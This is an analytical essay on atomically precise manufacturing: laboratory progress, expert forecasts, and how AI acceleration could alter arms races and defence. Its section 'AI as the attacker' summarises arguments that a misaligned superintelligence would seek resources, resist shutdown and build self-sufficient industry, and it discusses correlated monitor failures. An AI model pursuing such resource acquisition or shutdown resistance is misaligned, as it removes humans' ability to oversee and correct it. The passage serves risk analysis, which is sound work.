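Scientists have already made simple machine parts from proteins and DNA. *Computational design of mechanically coupled axle-rotor protein assemblies* (Courbet et al., 2022) describes proteins designed to fit together as an axle inside a ring. The parts could take different positions relative to each other, but nothing drove them in a chosen direction. DNA is easier to control. In DNA origami, short strands fold a long one into a planned shape. *A self-assembled nanoscale robotic arm controlled by electric fields* (Kopperger et al., 2018) describes an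 arm made this way, 25 nanometres long, that could swing to a chosen position within milliseconds and carry molecules from place to place.

A design that looks right on a computer can still fail in the laboratory, but researchers can test many designs and keep the ones that work. Suppose each new protein has an independent 10% chance of binding to its target. Testing 20 would then give about an 88% chance of finding at least one that works. A protein that binds to its target could be useful in a drug or a sensor, but it would be only one component of a machine. If a machine had ten untested joints, each with the same 10% chance of working, the chance that all ten would work the first time would be one in ten billion, so designers would have to test the joints separately before combining them.

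Drexler described the next steps in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015). Proteins and similar molecules would first assemble themselves into a tiny 3D printer that works in water. Motors would move its head along three axes in steps of about a nanometre. The head would uncover reactive spots on the product, where building blocks drifting in the water would attach, rather than pick up molecules itself. Engineers would use these printers to make better ones, gradually replacing the water with mechanical transport, until they had dry factories made of hard materials.

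The first printer would be too floppy to place small molecules accurately, because heat would shake its parts. The route therefore depends on getting from soft machines to hard ones. In an interview with Open Philanthropy, the physicist Richard Jones doubted that this was feasible. He also thought progress had been slow mainly because the science was difficult, while Drexler blamed a lack of agreement about whether APM was possible and how to pursue it.

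Drexler says that a long series of developments remains, and he expects design to be the bottleneck again, with AI determining how fast the work goes. That seems plausible for proteins, which laboratories can already make to order. It is less convincing for hard materials, where Moriarty's group had a computed design for a tool and still could not get a clear image of the diamond. It is fair to call protein design "unblocked", but it would be misleading to describe the whole route that way.

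### Smalley's fingers

The best-known objection to APM came from Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that machines could not do chemistry atom by atom. Controlling a reaction would mean controlling about ten atoms at once, and there would be no room for that many manipulators ("fat fingers"). The atoms would also stick to the manipulators ("sticky fingers").

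Drexler replied that his designs had no fingers. A machine would hold one reactive molecule by an ordinary bond, and the molecule's shape and the limits on its motion would determine how it reacted. He pointed to experiments that had already placed single atoms, and to the enzymes and ribosomes that position reactive molecules in every cell. In their final exchange, published in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003, Smalley accepted that enzymes do precise chemistry but objected that they need water, which greatly limits what they can make. Drexler answered that his factories would use mechanical transport and not need enzymes.

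The exchange settled little. Part of Smalley's argument was against a claim Drexler had not made, that an assembler could build anything. But he was right to ask what chemistry would work in a dry machine, and in 2003 there was very little experimental evidence on that question.

Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an article from a cryonics newsletter, concludes that the CBN results substantially support Drexler. Cryonicists want this to be true because they hope nanotechnology will one day repair frozen patients, but the conclusion is reasonable on the narrow point, since CBN's tools do precise chemistry in a vacuum. Stickiness is real, but chemists can adjust it. The CBN team made a tool pull reliably by changing one of its atoms and its legs. The fat-fingers problem has had an easier test so far, because a tall molecule can reach an open, flat surface much more easily than the inside of a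 half-built machine.

Official reviews have been cautious. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, reported that it had seen no evidence in the scientific literature that such machines were possible. In 2006, a US National Academy of Sciences committee spent four pages on the question. It identified no specific errors in Drexler's calculations but thought that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such a factory, and it recommended funding experiments. In a more sympathetic review, Rintamaki finds that the mathematics in *Nanosystems* works well enough to be interesting, even if the machines turn out slower or weaker than the book suggests, but that very few relevant experiments exist.

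### What is still missing

Rintamaki lists five milestones: mechanically controlled chemistry of any kind, a three-dimensional structure made this way, motors, an assembler, and a product large enough to see. Researchers have reached the first, and CBN's four-atom chains are a small start on the second. Nobody has built a motor by placing its atoms mechanically. The assembler arm described in *Nanosystems* would have about four million atoms.

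Freitas and Merkle want each fabricator to make blocks 200 nanometres wide, which is still far beyond current laboratory work. A diamond block of that size contains about 1.4 billion atoms. At 50 atoms a second, the speed of the hydrogen method, one block would take nearly 11 months, and a ten-centimetre cube would need about 10<sup>17</sup> blocks.

| | Best results on hard surfaces | What a nanofactory would need |
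|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | About 50 atoms a second for removing hydrogen, much slower for adding carbon | More than a million operations a second per device |
| **Errors** | 3% to 16% of carbon placements fail | About one in two billion, if half of the blocks are to be perfect |
| **Tools** | Each molecule works once, then the researchers move to another | Machines reload the tools automatically |
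| **Working in parallel** | One reaction at a time | Trillions at once |
| **Product** | Patterns of up to 18 added carbon atoms | Objects large enough to handle, including parts for another factory |

The error target is somewhat too strict, because a factory could repair mistakes, discard bad blocks or use designs that tolerate a few misplaced atoms. But inspection takes time. CBN's researchers take an image after every attempt, and a machine doing a million operations a second could not check its work in the same way.

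The speed and cost of production are much smaller problems for protein machines, because cells already make proteins quickly and in bulk. But researchers lack a protein or DNA machine that can build a wide range of useful products, including stiffer machines.

### What experts have estimated

In 2008, Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute surveyed participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) reported the median answers in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, which separates deliberate weapons from accidents:

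| By 2100 | Nanotechnology weapons | Nanotechnology accident |
|---|---|---|
| At least a million people killed | 25% | 5% |
| At least a billion people killed | 10% | 1% |
| Human extinction | 5% | 0.5% |

Respondents thus thought nanotechnology weapons were five to ten times as dangerous as nanotechnology accidents. This agrees with the engineering argument that nobody would build a free-living replicator by mistake, though the respondents may simply have heard that argument. They rated the weapons as likely as superintelligent AI to cause extinction. The survey is better evidence of how this community ranked the dangers than of how likely they were. It was informal, people who attend a conference on catastrophes are probably more worried than most, and few would have known the chemistry. Sandberg and Bostrom themselves advised treating the numbers with caution.

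For its 2015 review, Open Philanthropy asked people who knew the technology better, but only five of them. Drexler and Phoenix thought that atomically precise manufacturing powerful enough to change society or pose serious risks might be possible within a decade, given a lot of money and agreement on how to proceed. Moriarty, Jones and the neurotechnology researcher Adam Marblestone thought it was further away. The decade has passed without such manufacturing, but also without the large, coordinated effort that the shorter estimate assumed, so that estimate was never really tested. Drexler thought a well-organised project might build a nanofactory within ten years, but he did not expect this to happen.

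Plans have not been good guides either. Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Roadmap for Atomically Precise Manufacturing Now Available* (2008) announced a plan that more than 70 scientists, theorists and business leaders had worked on for three years. According to Rintamaki, the plan did not get funding.

*My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* (Snodin, 2022) gives the most detailed estimates. Snodin has a relevant doctorate and had worked on the subject full-time for about nine months, but he calls his numbers very rough and unstable. He thinks there is about a 50% chance that complex APM is possible and, if it is, a 10% to 50% chance that it could also be cheap and fast enough to count as consequential APM. Multiplying these gives a 5% to 25% chance that consequential APM is possible. Advanced nanotechnology also includes other kinds of machinery, so he roughly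 triples this, to between 20% and 70%.

If the technology is possible, his median date for its arrival is 2110. He guesses that the previous 35 years had covered perhaps a tenth of the distance to APM. At that rate the rest would take 315 years, so his median date would require much faster progress. The economist Robin Hanson guessed in 2013 that something similar was 100 to 300 years away.

Snodin estimates a 4% to 5% chance that advanced nanotechnology arrives by 2040. This includes a 1% to 2% chance that it arrives without transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, coming first. The remaining 3% or so is the chance that transformative AI comes first and leads to it. He gets that figure by multiplying three guesses: a 16% chance of transformative AI by 2040, a 50% chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible, and a 40% chance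 that AI would then lead to it before 2040.

Snodin made the first guess, 16%, before AI could write most of the code at leading AI companies, and it now looks low. If the chance of transformative AI by 2040 is 50%, the same calculation gives 10%, and if it is 80%, the calculation gives 16%. The third guess should probably rise too, because earlier AI would leave more time before 2040. Faster AI progress is much less reason to change the second guess, since AI cannot make an impossible machine possible.

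Newer forecasts are scarce. Traders on Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money, have put the arrival of a Drexler-style assembler about a year after superintelligent AI. They gave a 51% chance that the path to one would be through proteins, and no other path more than 13%. These markets are weak evidence, but the traders share Snodin's assumption that the date depends mainly on AI.

Because of CBN's work, Snodin's remark that methods for moving atoms with microscopes had hardly improved since 1989 is also out of date. He thought this route was less promising than proteins, but that if the technology turned out to be easier than expected, the most likely reason would be surprisingly fast progress on this route. CBN's chain of four carbon atoms should make that slightly more likely. But most of the difficulty lies in speed and scale, which CBN has not yet tackled.

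### Which abilities would come first

The first products will probably be sensors, medicines and computers, since these are valuable even in tiny quantities. In 2015 Drexler expected the first protein printers to make better laboratory instruments, and packages that could enter a cell, detect its chemical state and respond. He thought such printers would matter less at first than ordinary synthetic biology. Harder materials would later allow a computer with a few megabytes of memory to fit into a thousandth of the volume of a human cell. Snodin also tentatively expects cheaper, more powerful computers to arrive before the technology's main military effects.

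Mass-producing weapons would require the last of Rintamaki's milestones, the ability to make large objects. Replicators that survive outdoors would probably take longer still. Jones and Marblestone told Open Philanthropy that grey goo was a distant and perhaps unlikely possibility.

This order helps people defending against replicators, because they would have molecular sensors and better medicines well before there were any replicators to detect. It is less reassuring for nuclear-armed states. Gubrud fears that cheap sensors would expose missile submarines. That could happen without mature nanofactories, so the advantage of striking first could grow before anyone could mass-produce interceptors or shelters.

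The danger from small groups depends heavily on which route to nanotechnology they could use. CBN's method needs an ultra-high vacuum, temperatures near absolute zero and a staff of specialists, and its first and latest papers on the method each have more than 50 authors. A terrorist group could not easily copy that. Protein and DNA work uses equipment found in many biology laboratories, and AI is reducing the skill it takes. This route could therefore let small groups make dangerous weapons much earlier, but they would be biological weapons of a fairly familiar kind, which don't require a nanofactory.

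### How much warning there would be

All five people Open Philanthropy interviewed thought anyone watching the field closely would be extremely unlikely to be surprised by a sudden jump in dangerous abilities, unless a government ran a secret project like the Manhattan Project. They disagreed about how plausible such a project was. Snodin expects many years of obvious work by companies and universities. He thinks even a secret project would leave traces, because the relevant scientists would suddenly stop publishing.

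The field is small enough to watch. Snodin estimated that the world spent only $10 million to $100 million a year on work well aimed at advanced nanotechnology, most of it at the American company Zyvex and the project at Canadian Bank Note.

An outsider could have known who was working on that second project without knowing how far they had got. Snodin could name it in 2022, and patents gave some idea of its methods, but the paper on its new microscope method came out only in 2025, eight years after the company's purchase in 2017. This kind of uncertainty can be enough to start a race between rival governments.

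An early sign of progress would be tools that reload themselves, or many tools working at once, which would show that researchers had begun to solve the problems of speed and scale. A machine that could make working parts for a copy of itself would be a much later and more serious sign. Snodin notes that even AI that isn't transformative could shorten the time between these signs.

Even with long warning before the first nanofactory, there might be little time to respond once it existed. A kilogram of machinery that just met Snodin's threshold could grow to a thousand tonnes in two months. Defences that take years to design, test or negotiate would therefore have to be well under way while the best laboratories were still struggling to build something large enough to see.

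## How advanced AI could shift the balance

In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud argued that the worst case for an arms race would be for molecular manufacturing to arrive alongside advanced AI, or after AI was already well developed. Nanoscale machinery would be more complicated than anything engineers have designed before, so AI could greatly shorten the time between the first breakthrough and mass production. Nanofactories could then make enormous numbers of computers, which would make the AI more capable. Gubrud expected everything to happen too fast to control if nanofactories came after advanced AI, whereas people would have time to get used to machinery that copies itself if nanofactories came first.

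AI already does a growing share of the research at the companies that build it, while the best laboratories still place carbon two atoms at a time. If nanofactories are possible, they will probably arrive after advanced AI, which is the order that worried Gubrud. How dangerous that would be depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

### Faster design

The strongest case for expecting nanotechnology soon is in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), which argues that AI will probably fit a century of technological progress into a decade. The human research effort grows by about 4% a year. AI of a given quality gets about ten times cheaper to run each year, and the computing power available for it grows about 2.5-fold, so AI research labour grows roughly 25-fold a year. This has little effect on total research effort while AI contributes only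 a small share. But once AI did as much research as all human researchers together, the total would grow at close to the AI rate.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that making a century of progress in a decade would take a 600-fold increase in research effort. The estimate allows for discoveries getting harder to find and for researchers duplicating one another's work. In their conservative case, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over ten years. They include atomically precise manufacturing among the technologies that might then arrive, and warn that it could be used to make most of the other weapons they fear.

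They accept that physical experiments would slow progress, and raise their estimate of the required effort about tenfold to allow for this. They still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, partly because overall progress is an average across fields, so a few slow ones cannot hold it back. That reason does not apply to nanotechnology in particular, since a century of progress in mathematics would not produce a nanofactory if chemistry had barely advanced. They also expect simulations to replace some experiments, and AI to plan the rest much better. These reasons apply to nanotechnology, but nobody knows how far.

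A simple formula shows how much depends on the experiments. If a share *s* of a project's time goes on thinking and AI makes thinking *k* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*):

| Share of time spent on experiments | Speed-up if thinking is ten times faster | Speed-up if thinking takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.1 |

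Snodin guesses that APM would take another 315 years at the pace of recent decades. A speed-up of 1.8 would cut this to about 170 years, and a speed-up of 5.3 to about 60. Nobody has measured the share of nanotechnology research time that goes to experiments, but it seems large for work on hard surfaces, where Moriarty's group spent ten months on diamond and got a few blurred images. It is probably smaller for proteins, which laboratories can order and test in large numbers. Robots that ran many experiments at once would reduce the share for both.

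### What the 2026 measurements show

AI research is a likely place for an early speed-up because nearly all of it happens on computers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which AI succeeds half the time. That length was about an hour in March 2025 and has been doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. If the trend continued, they would reach a full working month in nine or ten months. But most of these are software tasks whose answers a computer can check, whereas finding out whether a reaction worked on a real diamond surface takes a physical experiment.

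Companies report uneven results from using AI in their own research. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It cautioned that overall progress would probably not keep up with measures such as the number of experiments run. OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* report (2026) in November. According to Udinmwen's summary, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), AI agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the coding needed to run models efficiently.

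The clearest sign that AI R&D is accelerating comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also found that AI's own work probably accounted for most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

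Google DeepMind reported the opposite in October 2026, finding no significant speed-up even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. It attributed its best recent model to more computing power and investment. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said AI that helps build its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The companies may differ in how well they use AI, but they also measure progress differently, and none is a neutral judge of its own speed.

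Forecasters disagree about what happens next. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating. A twofold speed-up rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would stop AI labour from helping at all, though such a shortage could still occur later.

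For nanotechnology, this evidence supports a much weaker conclusion than a century of progress in a decade. The best-documented speed-up is about twofold, in the field where AI has the most advantages. If that speed-up continues, it could make theoretical work in nanotechnology much faster within a few years, but there is no comparable measurement for experimental chemistry.

AI can hurt defenders even if it speeds up both sides' design work equally. Suppose a weapons project needs 16 years of design and four of testing, while the defence needs four years of design, four of testing and four of negotiation between governments. If both start together, the defence is ready eight years before the weapon. If AI makes design ten times faster and changes nothing else, the weapon takes 5.6 years and the defence 8.4, so the defence arrives almost three years after the weapon. Faster design favours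 whichever side has less testing and politics to get through. This will usually help the attacker, unless defenders start much earlier or automate their tests.

### Less skill needed

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that AI often favours attack. An AI with expert knowledge of viruses adds little to a national laboratory full of virologists, but could add a great deal to a small group that has none. Defenders have to develop vaccines or repair old infrastructure, which takes much longer than an attack. The three therefore want governments to keep malicious groups away from the most dangerous capabilities and the chips that run them.

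Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) reach a similar but more cautious conclusion in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*. They regard AI itself as broadly neutral, and expect the same system to favour attack in one field and defence in another. But exploiting an existing weakness usually takes less planning and coordination than protecting everything, so harmful uses are often easier to build and deploy. The balance depends on who can get the system, how easily they can modify it and what safeguards it has.

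Lack of skill has stopped attackers before. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, but failed largely because its members did not understand what they were working with. AI could give attackers that understanding but not the equipment, which a nanofactory could provide.

AI could supply the skill to make a weapon, and nanofactories could supply the equipment. Suppose one group in a thousand has the skill, one in a thousand has the equipment, and the two are independent. Only one group in a million then has both. Either AI or nanofactories alone would raise this to one in a thousand, but the two together would let every group make the weapon. This may be the best argument for Gubrud's claim about simultaneous arrival, though he was writing about states. The argument doesn't apply to a weapon that also needs a rare material, such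 as uranium.

Restricting access to AI would delay this more than prevent it. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given quality falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, training that costs $1 billion today would cost about $4 million in five years. Restricted nanofactories would be a longer-lasting barrier if the restrictions held. AI could help enforce the restrictions by inspecting designs faster than people can. But attackers could also use AI to disguise a weapon as something harmless, and they would have to succeed only once.

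### Larger leads between rivals

Gubrud expected the leader to reach nanotechnology only a few years before its rivals. AI could make that lead matter more. If AI made research ten times faster, a rival one year behind would lack advances that take ten years at today's pace.

MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a lead can widen even when both sides follow the same path. With steady exponential growth, a country that starts a year late is always behind by the same ratio. But suppose the growth rate keeps rising, so that the leader's capability after *t* years is proportional to 1/(10 − *t*), while a follower one year behind has 1/(11 − *t*). The leader's advantage is 1.2 to 1 after five years, 2 to 1 after nine and 11 to 1 after 9.9. Real growth would level off before then, and the follower could catch up if it was still free to do so.

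A large lead helps the leader both to attack and to defend. It makes Drexler's early plan, in which one side gets far enough ahead to build a shield for everybody, more plausible than Gubrud thought, but it also makes conquest more plausible. The lead could shrink if a rival steals the leader's AI model, which is only a large computer file, or if the leader is slow to turn better software into working factories.

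A state that expects to lose an AI race might act before its rival wins. Drexler (2025), in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, warns that such a state could see a threat to its existence and respond in extreme ways, possibly including nuclear ones. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to sabotage any AI project that seems close to giving one state dominance, and they think fear of sabotage could discourage such projects. Sabotage is more feasible against AI than against nanotechnology, because a data centre that uses as much power as a city is much easier to find than a factory the size of a microwave oven. Rival governments may therefore feel they have to act before the first nanofactory exists.

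Drexler thinks uncertainty gives states a better option. No government can be confident about how fast AI will improve, what its rivals have invented or stolen, or how a war between AI-equipped forces would go. More intelligence work will not remove these doubts, so betting on victory is reckless. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), writing for OpenAI, interviewed senior national security leaders and found deep technical uncertainty to be a central theme, which supports Drexler's premise.

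He also argues that a country would gain less from winning than it might seem. Suppose that AI and cheap manufacturing make the world a thousand times richer, and that a government values wealth logarithmically, so that each tenfold increase is worth the same. If the country kept half of the world's wealth, its gain over today would be worth log<sub>10</sub>(1,000), or 3 units. Raising its share to 90% would increase that gain to only about 3.26. A bid for dominance would therefore be worth making only if the chance of failure was below about 8%, even if failure left the country as rich as it is today.

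This calculation leaves out the fear of being attacked. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler concedes that although abundance reduces the motive for conquest, it does not provide security. Doubt about who would win a war makes starting one less attractive, but doubt about whether a rival is about to strike makes it more attractive. AI would produce both kinds of doubt, so uncertainty favours cooperation only if governments can reassure each other that no attack is coming.

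### Automated production and command

States have always needed people to produce for war, and this has limited how much they can produce. Gubrud observes that even highly motivated workers get tired, make mistakes and go home to rest, and that people resist being "herded into senseless wars". An AI good enough to run mines, factories and armies would remove these limits. He adds that a fully automated industry could in principle copy itself, though ordinary factories would do so much more slowly than nanofactories. Much of his argument would therefore hold even if nanofactories proved impossible.

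MacAskill and Moorhouse now expect something similar. Robots that build robots and power stations might double their output every few years or months, and possibly much faster later. Humanity's energy use equals only about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and collecting the light that falls on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts could provide a hundred times more. The extra energy would relax the limit that makes a short head start less valuable in an arms race. With a hundred terawatts instead of one, a state could keep doubling its machinery every fifteen minutes until it had 900,000 tonnes instead of 9,000.

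Automated production could help attackers or defenders, but it most helps a government willing to put nearly everything into growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that authoritarian states would find this easier. They also think swarms of small drones are currently much cheaper to build than to stop, whereas Hammes expects cheap drones to help defenders. Both views can be right, because Hammes is thinking of armies that try to take ground, while MacAskill and Moorhouse are thinking of weapons meant to kill many people.

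In a note to *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024), Drexler calls the idea of "defense-dominant technologies" misleading because it assumes that both sides deploy on about the same scale. If stopping one tonne of weapons takes ten tonnes of defences, the technology favours attack by ten to one, but a defender with a thousand times as much equipment as the attacker still has a hundred times what it needs.

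Governments would have such an advantage over a small group, though they might still not stop every attack. A state would have it over an equal rival only if both had agreed to build defences instead of weapons and each could check that the other was doing so. Drexler's point is therefore a good reason to look beyond cost ratios, but it means peace between states would depend on an agreement rather than on the technology.

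Automated command is more clearly useful to an aggressor. A government defending its country can usually find people willing to fight, but soldiers sometimes refuse to invade a neighbour or fire on a crowd. Machines that always obeyed would remove that restraint. They would also help a defender who had to react within seconds, as in the crowded oceans Gubrud describes, but nobody could then stop a mistaken counterattack.

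Political leaders would also have less time to decide. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the Cuban missile crisis happening ten times faster, so that it lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the Americans had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a far riskier course.

### Monitoring and countermeasures

AI may help defenders most by watching continuously. A shield that wrongly attacked a thousand harmless specks a day would attack only about one if AI made it a thousand times more accurate. But attackers would use AI to make their machines look harmless, and defenders would learn how well the disguise worked only when they encountered it.

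AI could also design a countermeasure soon after somebody identified a threat, but defenders would still have to build and distribute it. This matters because Drexler expects large-scale defences to arrive last, since they need all the other new abilities. He expects secure software first, because AI is already good at programming and proving theorems, then trustworthy monitoring, which depends on that software, and later vast production capacity. He thinks faster AI could shorten this sequence but would not change its order.

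If he is right, states will be able to mass-produce weapons before they have deployed the defences. He hopes that governments will plan in advance for a late but quick switch from competition to defence, which he calls a pivot. This could work if rivals were still roughly equal at that point, but a government with a large and growing lead would have much less reason to give up its lead.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants work on defensive technologies to start sooner. He argues that people can choose which technologies to speed up, and that market incentives alone will not prioritise the ones that protect people. Better air filters, disease detection and secure software make everyone harder to attack, without anyone having to decide who the good side is or give a central authority power over everyone else. He thinks free societies last longer where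 defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland.

Buterin's approach suits nanotechnology in one important respect, because many of these defences work whatever produced the threat. It is much less promising against weapons that nobody has thought of yet, or against a state that can overwhelm local defences. Fitting filters to millions of buildings also takes years, and faster AI progress leaves less time to do it.

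### A head start in cryptography

In December 2026, AI gave defenders the kind of warning they would want with nanotechnology. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, then issued a joint statement on 5 December. The statement named no algorithms, and both companies are withholding their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Three days before the statement, the National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to switch to those standards faster. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the Americans, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

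Defenders had about as good a start as they could have hoped for. Anthropic and OpenAI discovered the problem and chose to warn people, and a replacement already existed. The US standards agency had published it in 2024, about eight years after it began looking for one. Yet even with a head start and some of the world's best engineers, the two companies plan to make their own switch only in the first half of 2027. Many hospitals, banks and small firms will probably take longer. Switching also can't protect messages that somebody has already recorded and may decode later.

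The two companies made their discoveries separately, so secrecy may not last long. If a less responsible developer is six months behind and defenders need seven months to switch, attackers have a month before the defenders finish. Withholding a method is useful only while nobody else can find it, and better AI makes it easier to find.

A weapon that nanofactories could make would be harder to prepare for in most respects:

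| | Weakness in cryptography | New weapon for nanofactories |
|---|---|---|
| **Is a defence ready?** | Yes, since 2024 | Only if somebody foresaw that kind of threat |
| **How do defenders install it?** | Mostly as software | As physical machines, unless suitable ones are already in place |
| **Does a warning reveal the secret?** | Very little, because users only have to switch | Perhaps a lot, because people need to know what to guard against |
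| **How long does secrecy help?** | Until somebody else finds the weakness | Until somebody else finds or leaks the design |

One advantage for defenders is that knowing how to design a nanotechnology weapon would not enable anyone to make it until a nanofactory existed. Defenders could have years to prepare while others tried to build the machinery. Once factories were widespread and could make unapproved designs, that protection would disappear, and a design file could be as dangerous as a method for breaking codes. Defenders could therefore have a head start like the one in cryptography, or a much longer one, but mainly before factories spread. Whoever built the first factory could also use it to build defences before anyone else had a factory, if the designs were ready and tested.

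Telling a government first is also less reassuring when the conflict is between states. The National Security Agency both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, and a weakness that nobody else knows about is useful for either task. Similarly, a company that told its government how to make a new nanoweapon would give that government a head start in both attack and defence, and rival governments would have to guess which it had chosen.

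### Checking that others keep an agreement

Human inspectors who visit every few months could not enforce Gubrud's proposed limits on weapons production if factories doubled in days. AI could watch production continuously and compare each factory's use of power and raw materials with what its owners said it made. With the structured transparency Drexler proposes in *Security without Dystopia*, the AI could report violations without revealing other secrets. MacAskill and Moorhouse go further and suggest that rivals might let a neutral AI enforce a treaty, or build mutually verifiable limits into their automated armies.

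Better verification helps states that would rather not fight but are afraid of being cheated. It works only if both sides trust the monitoring software. Drexler expects AI to write programs along with mathematical proofs, which anyone could check, that the programs behave as specified. This would be a large improvement, but a proof about a program cannot show that the machine in the factory is running it, that the sensors are genuine, or that the specification covers every way to cheat. Monitoring equipment in declared factories also cannot detect a secret factory, though satellites and other intelligence might if it used enough power.

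Too much openness could make a crisis worse. A monitor that revealed the exact position of every weapon would help an aggressor destroy them all in a surprise attack. Each side would want to know how many weapons the other had without knowing where they were. Structured transparency suits this problem because an agreement could specify which facts the monitor may release.

### AI as the attacker

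All of these benefits assume that AI does what its users want. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, do not expect a superintelligent AI to. Developers train AI systems instead of writing their goals line by line, so they cannot be sure what goals a system will end up with. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence with almost any goals that differ from ours would want more resources and would not want people to switch it off. To act freely, it would need an industry that did not depend on human workers, and molecular machinery could be a quick way to get one. Living things show that tiny machines can copy themselves using common materials and sunlight.

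Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know which technology such an AI would use. A beginner playing a chess champion cannot predict the champion's moves, but can be fairly sure who will win.

Several reasons for confidence in the defence would not hold if the attacker were an AI. In Drexler's account, the defender has local knowledge and prepared positions, but an AI that ran the defender's sensors and factories would have the same knowledge and might control the positions. People have little incentive to build free-living replicators, but an AI that did not need air, food or a living world might have more. The threat of retaliation against cities would also do little to deter such an AI.

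An AI would need electricity, spare parts and new chips to keep running, and people currently supply all of these. Until machines could replace those people, an AI that destroyed humanity would probably destroy itself too. Automated industry would therefore remove a safeguard, even if its owners built it for peaceful reasons.

The comparison with chess also has limits. The rules of chess are fully known, and a computer can easily play millions of practice games, but nobody knows all the reactions that a nanofactory would need. CBN's first tool behaved unpredictably on bare silicon, and its researchers used the results of real experiments to redesign it. A superintelligent AI might need far fewer experiments, but it would probably still need some. It would have to run laboratories, or persuade people to run them, and each experiment would give somebody a chance to notice what it was doing.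 This protection weakens as AI manages more laboratories on its own.

Drexler disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether advanced AI must have goals of its own. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he describes intelligence as a resource. A large project could use competing AI systems to propose plans, people to choose among them, specialised systems to carry out limited tasks, and others to check for mistakes. None of these systems would need a lasting goal of its own. Drexler accepts that a system that persistently pursued unlimited goals would be dangerous, and that AI might deceive its developers. But he thinks dangerous goals depend on how people build and use AI, and do not come automatically with great ability.

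His argument gives good reason to think that a safe arrangement is possible. It gives less reason to expect one, because a company or government in a hurry could leave out the checks, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that some people would deliberately give AI harmful goals. The checks might also fail together. If three independent monitors each catch 90% of harmful plans, only one harmful plan in a thousand gets past all three. But if the monitors have similar training and all miss the same 5% of harmful plans, at least that 5% gets through, however many similar monitors are added.

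Such shared failures would be especially dangerous in a nanofactory where AI designed the products, approved them, ran the machinery and watched for misuse. Physical limits on what the factory can make would not fail in the same way. For example, a plant that can make only water filters cannot make weapons, whatever instructions the AI running it gives.

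## What developers and governments should do under uncertainty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that technologies with both peaceful and military uses should spread widely if they favour defence, but not if they favour attack and could cause a catastrophe. It concludes that governments should restrict AI that can engineer weapons of mass destruction.

Part of their reason is that many defenders are slow to make repairs. Power and water companies may run software for years without updating it, because the system has to keep running or because its maker has gone out of business. A web browser that gets frequent updates is much safer from attackers with the same tools. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, people who oppose all restrictions on AI think its abilities favour defence. The two camps seem to disagree about whether AI favours attack or defence,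 rather than about the rule.

The rule is hard to apply to nanofactories, because the same one could make air filters or munitions. It is easier to apply to particular machines. Fixed sensors and plants that can make only water filters should spread. Nobody should build free-living replicators, which nanofactories do not need. Private owners should not have unrestricted nanofactories while a single owner could use them to kill a great many people. The rule helps least between states, because nobody has the authority to restrict a powerful government.

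### Two ways to be wrong

A government that does not know which side nanotechnology favours could make either of two mistakes. It could let the technology spread when it favours attack, or restrict it when it favours defence. Let *p* be the chance that the technology favours attack, *S* the loss from wrongly spreading it and *R* the loss from wrongly restricting it. The expected loss is *pS* if the government lets it spread and (1 − *p*)*R* if the government restricts it. Restriction is the better bet when

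*p* > *R* / (*R* + *S*).

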